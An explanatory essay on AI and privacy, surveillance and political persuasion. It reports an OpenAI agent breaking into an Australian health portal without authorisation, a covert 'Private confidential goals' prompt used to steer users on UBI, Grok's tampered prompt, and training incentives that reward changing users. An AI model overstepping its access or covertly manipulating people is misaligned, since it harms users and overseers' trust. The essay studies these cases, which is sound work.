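Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence and said "It wasn't asked to", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). So the answer to the first question is yes. Whether Shah and colleagues would call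 it misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agent knew. The failed attempts at the first agency suggest that it had met a refusal, but not how it interpreted the refusal. People still made the decisions that exposed the portal, including running an agent with fewer safeguards where it could reach real websites.

It is much less clear whether this was a privacy harm. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed "at this stage" to have accessed any. On this evidence, an AI system clearly exceeded its instructions, but no patient is known to have lost privacy. The same behaviour could have exposed patients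 if their records had been on that server.

They might not have found out for a long time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The team sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff began to deal with it about 36 hours later.

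### What would stop each leak

Better alignment in the narrow sense would help most with the sensitive notes, the tactless email and the break-in. Engineers can also add protections that do not depend on the model's judgement. For example, an agent without access to the librarian's calendar cannot reveal her appointment, and a training run without internet access cannot reach a Medicare server. Human attackers could also have exploited the flaw in the portal, so the government had to fix it whatever OpenAI did. It closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

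Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting personal details and repeated passages from the data before training. They can also add random noise during training, which limits how much any one record affects the weights but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Training a model to refuse to recite its training data is a weaker defence, as the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT showed.

Users can keep some information out of ChatGPT's memory by rewording their messages. Dash and colleagues built a tool that predicts which sensitive notes ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a different wording. Over 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user, while keeping close to the original meaning. But the librarian needs advice about her own illness, and a vaguer question could easily get her a less useful answer.

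Aligning the language model would not remove the trackers. Browser software can block them, but only for people who install it. Operators can remove them, make conversation titles vaguer or measure use without collecting the content of conversations. Before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been receiving conversation titles. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the leak, but most of the other platforms they contacted had not announced a fix. Where tracking benefits an operator and harms its users, the operator may need a legal incentive to stop. Users have brought class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers, and Oliveira and colleagues reported their findings to European data protection authorities.

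Law can also make companies disclose an agent's break-in sooner. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but the review itself does not create a duty to report.

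## Surveillance: AI used to watch people on purpose

Surveillance means watching people systematically in order to influence or control them. The operator collects the information on purpose, such as when a police force stores the face of everyone who walks past a camera. In a leak, by contrast, information reaches someone the operator never meant to inform, as when a health chatbot's tracker sends a patient's question to an advertising company.

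Recording people has been cheap for decades, but most recordings went unexamined because somebody had to watch the footage or listen to the calls. This gave the recordings a kind of practical obscurity, which AI weakens by making them cheap to examine as well.

Suppose a police force records 10,000 hours of phone calls a month. Listening to them all in real time would take about 60 full-time staff and, at $20 an hour, cost $200,000. Software could instead transcribe the calls for $3,600 at OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.006 a minute, and newer services charge less. A language model could then read the transcripts and flag the suspicious ones. An hour of talk contains roughly 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for), so at an assumed $1 per million tokens, reading everything would cost another $120. Transcription and reading together would cost less than 2%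 as much as human listeners.

The model will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 hours, staff have to listen to about 100 innocent hours, which adds only $2,000. If just one of the 10,000 hours contains a real plot, about 99% of the flagged hours are innocent. These errors add little to police spending but may harm the people who are investigated.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a US company, runs a search engine for faces. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court opinion, explains how it works. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and software converts each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's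 name, friends, religion and politics. Clearview once served private companies, but its only customers now are US government agencies and their contractors.

Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company has largely ignored the fines. Clearview said it had collected more than 50 billion photos when Fortune (2024) reported the Dutch fine, and more than 60 billion a year later. The privacy group noyb has therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make Clearview's executives personally liable.

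In the UK, the dispute is over whether national law applies to a foreign company that serves foreign police. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to fine it, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began hearing Clearview's challenge on 19 October 2026, as reported in Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). In Canada, Clearview lost a similar argument in February 2026, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026).

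US law has restricted who may search Clearview's database more than the searching itself. A settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union bars Clearview from giving private parties access unless it complies with Illinois's biometric privacy law. A separate class-action settlement would have given people in the database payment tied to a 23% stake in the company. The appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 because people outside four favoured states had no separate representative, but it held that a fair settlement didn't have to stop Clearview's searches. Breaking the Illinois law has also become less costly. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a 2026 ruling limits damages in federal cases in Illinois to one award per person instead of one per scan.

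### Calls, messages and work

By 2021 some US prisons were using Verus, a program that transcribes prisoners' calls and searches them for keywords. US courts generally allow prisons to monitor prisoners' calls, except those with lawyers, if they warn the prisoners. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that the UK's former system for intercepting communications in bulk lacked adequate safeguards and violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court did not rule out all bulk interception, so a government with better safeguards may still analyse messages at scale.

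Employers can use the same methods to watch staff. Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres in the UK, used face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. In February 2024 the ICO ordered it to stop, because ID cards could have recorded attendance instead and staff were in a weak position to refuse. The ICO objected to Serco using the software at all, even though it had recorded attendance as Serco wanted.

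### Protest and police purchases in China

The most detailed evidence that face recognition reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports and compared them with government contracts, including 28,023 purchases by police and other public security bodies from face-recognition companies.

They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture, an area smaller than a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police, so the researchers also predicted each prefecture's unrest from local weather, such as thunder, at times when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest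 predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The effect of the software on later protest is harder to measure, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures with different amounts of the software. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Software and cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI purchases by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which is some evidence that the result does not simply reflect modern, well-run local government.

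Although nobody controlled the weather, police forces chose how much software to buy, and those that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. The main estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and its margin of error overlaps with the one for hospitals and schools. In quarters with average weather, extra software was associated with almost no difference in unrest. The design also can't show whether police detained organisers early or people stayed at home out of fear. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

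*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, although this result is a correlation. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, possibly by moving it a few streets away, and made no reliable difference to a city's total. If fear of being seen were enough to deter protest, cameras alone would have had a larger effect, so the paper argues that face recognition works mainly by letting the authorities find organisers before a protest grows.

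The technology also spreads through trade. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract that followed unrest. Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology, according to a report covered by iAfrica. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that what a government gains from such systems may depend on its existing institutions and on civil society.

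### Chilling effects

People who believe they are being watched may say and read less, even if nobody ever punishes them, which is called a chilling effect. David Karpa tested for this effect in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors internet traffic (*Surveillance Silences the Informed*). In November 2023, 5,025 people answered questions about protest and about Russia's war in Ukraine. First, one randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government can access their online activity, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read only ordinary instructions.

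The reminder raised the share of "prefer not to answer" responses by 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on a harmless question about working hours. The rise was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Karpa's explanation is that people who follow foreign news know how far their views differ from the official line. The message about encryption made no clear difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it.

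The 3.3 points measure the effect of one reminder on people who already lived under surveillance. The full effect of surveillance could be much larger, since the comparison group may have been censoring itself too. But skipping a survey question is easy, and doing so doesn't show that anyone stopped talking to friends about politics.

The evidence that surveillance affects what people read is less direct. In 2016 Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Views fell by 20–30%, depending on the measure, but other changes in public interest may explain part of the fall. Neither study tested AI, but both are relevant because AI makes it easier to analyze large amounts of data, and so more reasonable to believe that a person or program is reading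 everything.

### The case for watching

Police who defend these tools often point to victims of crime. In 2019 US investigators had images of child abuse that showed the abuser's face, but they didn't know his name. Clearview found the same man in the background of a stranger's photograph, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison. One success like this doesn't establish how often such searches work.

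Claims that face recognition has helped large numbers of people need care. In 2018 Indian authorities reported that face recognition had matched nearly 3,000 missing children in Delhi in four days. The next year the government told a court that the software was less than 1% accurate. Better evidence comes from a 2024 study of 268 US cities, in which Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of face recognition to lower homicide rates. Cities chose when to adopt it, though, so other changes in policing may account for some of the difference.

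### Limits in law and in contracts

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. It also bans untargeted copying of face images from the internet to build databases, and using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not apply to national security, and it does not ban police from using face recognition on recorded images.

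Other rules may still forbid a particular search. Austrian police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

AI developers can also set limits in their contracts. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to ASIS's *Legal Report*. In 2026 the department sought to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That wording would allow many kinds of surveillance. US immigration authorities, for example, have bought phone location data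 from brokers, as Cushing and Masnick note on Techdirt. A language model could combine such records into a file on each person.

After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The department maintained that the designation still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld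 a separate designation under a different law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have protected people only from surveillance with Claude. The August ruling accepted that the department may choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reports. The limit also never covered people outside the US. Anthropic's complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, also argued that Claude could not "safely or reliably" carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike an objection based on rights, this one gets weaker as models improve.

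### Why obedience helps the watcher

Apart from errors such as the one in Austria, most of these systems did what their operators intended, including the software in the earlier example of a government that identifies demonstrators. That government misused the software, but when police look for a kidnapped child, many voters accept the loss of privacy for everyone else who is scanned. Software that followed its operators' instructions more reliably would be better at both identifying demonstrators and finding kidnapped children.

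Surveillance once required the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. An obedient AI agent could take over some of the desk work too. This is one reason some researchers connect surveillance with lasting authoritarian rule.

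These systems may also outlast the policy that justified them. Karpa and his co-authors describe a "ratchet effect", in which surveillance infrastructure is hard to dismantle once a government has built it. A database set up to find missing children would be just as useful to a later government that wants to find its critics.

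## Persuasion and manipulation: what chatbots can do to political opinions

Chatbots can change people's political opinions. Suppose a man who opposes universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, asks a chatbot whether the government should introduce it. Ten minutes later, he supports it. The chatbot has persuaded him, in the broad sense of changing his view by any means. Whether it has also manipulated him depends on how it changed his view, and philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation.

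### What makes influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. A manager who wants her sales team to stay late could argue that they would earn more commission, or she could threaten to fire them. In both cases the team would know why they were staying, whereas people who are manipulated don't fully know why they acted as they did.

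On this view, whether influence is manipulation depends on whether you are aware of it, not on the quality of the reasoning. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends put martinis in front of you, they are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing, so they aren't manipulating you. If other friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about how fattening alcohol is, they are manipulating you, even though the articles lead you to the choice you already thought best.

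Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative, which is a common objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses this objection and the main alternative definitions. One is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do that if it worked as well as people imagine, but hardly any real tactic bypasses reason completely. If every appeal to something other than reason counted, a gruesome warning about texting while driving would be manipulation too.

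The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators corrupt a person's thinking rather than bypass it. They try to give the person a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a focus on something that hardly matters. In 2025 he extended this account to pressure, arguing that nagging works when people give in against their better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. His account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It is still unclear whether pressure always works this way. Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief a manipulator tries to induce has to be false in fact, or only in the manipulator's opinion.

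Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were interested in AI systems that manipulate people without their designers meaning them to. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- Incentive: influencing people would raise the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. (This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.)
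- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

The four criteria for manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) are all hard to apply. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. Almost every user is ignorant of something about how a chatbot works, so covertness needs a threshold for how much ignorance counts. To call a change in someone's politics harmful, you have to compare their new views with the ones they would otherwise have held, and people will disagree about which are better.

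On most of these accounts, manipulation evades or exploits a person's judgement. That is enough to classify many cases, but whether some chatbots count as manipulative depends on which account is used.

### One-sided facts and invented ones

A chatbot can manipulate someone even if everything it says is true. Suppose the chatbot tells the man only true things about UBI, but mentions only points in favour. If he asked for the case for UBI, this isn't manipulation on any of the accounts, since he knows he is hearing one side. If he asked for neutral advice and the company had secretly told the chatbot to favour UBI, it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, and also on Noggle's, because the chatbot steers his attention away from facts that matter to his decision. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and so tells you about real recent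 crashes.

Now suppose the chatbot openly argues for UBI but invents a trial in which the payments doubled employment. The man knows it is trying to persuade him but not that the trial is fictional, so he can't judge the argument properly. If the company told the chatbot to make up evidence, this is deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation.

But language models also make things up when nobody wants them to. Deception normally requires a speaker who intends someone to believe what the speaker thinks is false, and it is unclear how to apply this to a language model. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, avoids this problem by holding that people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether the method reveals real reasons. On that view, a company that deploys a persuasive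 chatbot without checking its facts is manipulating users through negligence, whether or not the model intends anything.

### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated topics. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Users noticed quickly, and Grok later withdrew the claims, citing a South African court ruling that had called them imagined, according to The Express Tribune.

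xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each question. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock, as SpaceDaily reports. Grok told users that its "creators at xAI" had given it the instruction (a reply that Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, quote), but a chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, since it may be inventing them.

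The instruction was hidden but its effects were obvious, so on the hidden-influence account this was at best a failed attempt at manipulation. On Noggle's account, it was an attempt to spread a false belief, and it doesn't matter that people noticed the effects.

Whether Grok departed from its operator's intentions depends on who counts as the operator. If xAI's explanation is true, an insider misused Grok to produce replies the company didn't want. The insider probably didn't want them in this form either. David Harris, a lecturer in AI ethics, suggested to CNN (2025) that someone at xAI may have wanted Grok to hold certain political views, but that Grok was not "doing what they would have intended". (He also suggested that outsiders might have flooded Grok with misleading posts, but xAI's statement makes this less likely.) A model that followed the instruction more sensibly would have brought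 up South Africa only where it fitted the conversation, and fewer people would have noticed, so a more obedient system could have been more useful to the person misusing it, as with face recognition.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted ratings nearly 12 points toward its assigned position. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

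The researchers also tried to make the chatbots more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o from 2024. Extra training of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

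Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, a gain of about 2.3 points on the scale. Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average. This may somewhat reassure people who fear that chatbots will exploit personal data to win arguments. But even without that data, a chatbot can adapt to what someone types during the conversation.

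The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

Models seem to persuade people by making many claims, and to become less accurate as they make more. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, which suggests that false claims don't persuade people better than true ones. The researchers also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

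These experiments mostly show persuasion, since the chatbots argued openly for one side. But participants who believed a false claim made a mistake, so part of the effect is manipulation on Noggle's account, if a belief only has to be false to count as a mistake. Nobody has measured how large that part is. The false claims were also a departure in the sense of the first question, because the prompt asked for high-quality facts, though a campaign that cared only about winning votes might still be satisfied with them.

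### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can change what people do, since a changed survey answer may not lead to action. Chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and a signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. It also made people more likely to let a donation go to the organisation behind the petition.

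The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second it was 0.18. Neither is clearly different from zero. These correlations compare chatbots rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. With only eight strategies, a real correlation would also be easy to miss.

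More direct evidence suggests that opinions and actions respond to different things. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting petition signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who did. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by getting supporters to act, even if it changed no one's opinion.

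Some of these strategies are closer to manipulation than supplying facts is. One plays on the regret people might feel if they don't act, and another moves people from a small commitment to a larger one. If non-coercive pressure counts as manipulation, these strategies may qualify. On the hidden-influence account, they would qualify only if people didn't notice what the chatbot was doing. But helping supporters plan when and how to act worked about as well, and few people would object to that.

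In both sets of experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Hackenburg and his co-authors acknowledge in both papers that it may be hard to get people to do this voluntarily.

### Eight weeks of stealth

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 participants entered the main experiment, which ran from August to late September 2026.

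For one randomly chosen group, the assistant's prompt included a section headed "Private confidential goals". The section contained an instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of UBI when the subject came up naturally, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. The other participants used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

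| | Eight weeks of stealth argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

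The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The 1-point change in support could be zero, since its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

One reason is that people rarely discussed topics that let the assistant bring up UBI. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered UBI, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

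Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so lack of exposure can't fully explain why the stealth approach was less persuasive. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more arguments for the assigned side, but were no more persuaded.

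Passing remarks may be weak arguments. Timing could matter too, because participants answered questions immediately after the overt conversation but often days or weeks after a stealth remark. If the overt effect faded as it did in the UK experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, roughly twice the effect on those who heard the stealth argument.

The stealth group is the clearest test of manipulation in these experiments, because the assistant hid its goal from people who were using it for something else. They had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, but they didn't know the topic or the method. An earlier test on the same platform suggests a hidden slant can work better when people discuss the subject at length. Participants were paid to talk about social media with an assistant that either gave a balanced view or quietly favoured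 social media. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The experiment also tested only one issue, UBI, which the researchers chose partly because many Americans have no firm opinion about it. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But a company that wanted to influence its users could tilt every political answer to the left or right, which would give it many more chances to persuade them. It could also train the model for persuasion instead of just changing the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much either would increase the effect.

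### The arithmetic of reach

The effect of a chatbot on a vote depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves them:

Shift in the vote = share of voters reached × average effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

If 2% of voters had an overt conversation that moved them by 21 percentage points, and the whole effect lasted until election day, the vote would shift by 0.02 × 21, or about 0.4 points. In a referendum with 10 million voters, 200,000 people would have the conversation and 42,000 would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the gap would change by 84,000 votes, or 0.84 points, which would decide only a very close referendum.

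The real figure would probably be lower. If 40% of the effect lasted, the shift would be about 0.17 points. The 21-point estimate also comes from a chatbot that argued against whatever each person believed, while a real campaign argues for one side and will often reach people who already agree. If half the people it reached were already on its side, the shift would fall to about 0.08 points. The opposing campaign's chatbots could cancel some of that shift.

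The 2% figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence about the true share. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These are shares of conversations, not of voters. At the 0.5% rate, someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot before an election would have about one concerning elections or voting.

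Stealth persuasion affects each person less but could reach far more people. If 42% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved them by 1 point on average, the total shift would again be about 0.4 points. Only a company with a very popular chatbot could do this, whereas a party or a foreign government would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. But the true effect could easily be zero. The 1-point estimate also comes from people who were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, on a platform that encouraged them to discuss the economy.

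### Who intends the influence

When a company secretly tells its chatbot to favour a policy and the chatbot does so, the system is aligned in the narrow sense and the company is misusing it. A party whose chatbot openly and accurately argues for its policies does only what its canvassers already do. If the party learns that a third of the chatbot's claims are false and keeps it running, the party has accepted the harm, even though it never asked for false claims.

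The operator's intent can be harder to determine when the influence comes from training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were probably similar in size, so the likely cause is the way OpenAI trained them. OpenAI hasn't published its methods in enough detail for outsiders to know whether the added persuasiveness was intended or was a by-product of training for something else. A model might even learn to manipulate people because doing so raises its score in training, which would make it unaligned in the narrow sense.

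A chatbot influences opinions through what it says, so outside auditors can check for influence by asking it the same political questions every week and looking for changes in the answers. Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, would expose a crude instruction like the one given to Grok, but not a slant that came from training.

Companies also have a commercial reason for restraint. Participants in the stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment, but they were being paid, and a paying customer could switch to another chatbot.

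## How a training objective can reward changing the user

A system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody has told it to. If its score depends on how people react, for example on whether they click, it can raise the score by giving them what they already like or by changing what they like, and a click adds the same amount in either case.

Suppose a recommendation model twice chooses whether to show a user a calm post or an outraged one. She has a 30% chance of clicking on a calm post each time. Her chance of clicking on an outraged post starts at 25% but rises to 50% after she has seen one.

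| First post, then second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Calm, outrage | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Outrage, calm | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| Outrage, outrage | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |

A model that plans only one step ahead shows calm posts both times, for an expected 0.6 clicks, while a model that plans over both steps shows outrage posts both times, for an expected 0.75. Mark never mentioned outrage, and the model needs no concept of manipulation. The gain comes entirely from the change in the user. If her tastes had stayed fixed, two outrage posts would have earned only 0.5 expected clicks.

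A model that plans further ahead can gain from smaller changes in the user. If seeing outrage raised her click rate only to 31%, showing it to her wouldn't increase her expected clicks over two steps, but it would over seven. A model that considers only the next click can also cause harm. If a friend sends her one outraged post, her click rate for outrage rises to 50%, and the model will show her outrage from then on.

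### Algorithms that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The term means a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A recommender's data come from its users, so it can cause this shift by changing their interests or by making some of them leave. A feed that drives away people whose clicks are hard to predict becomes more accurate on average without getting better at predicting anyone. The shift can also be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

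Designers can try to keep an algorithm from changing users in harmful ways by making it short-sighted, so that it doesn't learn from the later effects of its choices. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the algorithm doesn't act on it. They built unit tests, very simple environments that check for a single fault, to find out when an incentive stays hidden.

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Always cooperating therefore earns half a point more per round than always defecting, but a program that maximises only its present reward should defect. A program that mostly cooperates fails the test. Cooperation here represents any action that increases later reward by changing later conditions, and isn't bad in itself.

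Simple learning algorithms almost always passed. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at selection, so their behaviour spread.

A company might do something similar by hand. If it tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may select a version that changes its users, even though every version predicts only the next click.

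Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The result doesn't show how much real readers change, because the researchers assumed that showing an article always increases interest in its topic. They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from its actions. It worked well in the unit tests but not in the news feed.

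### Which changes in taste are safe

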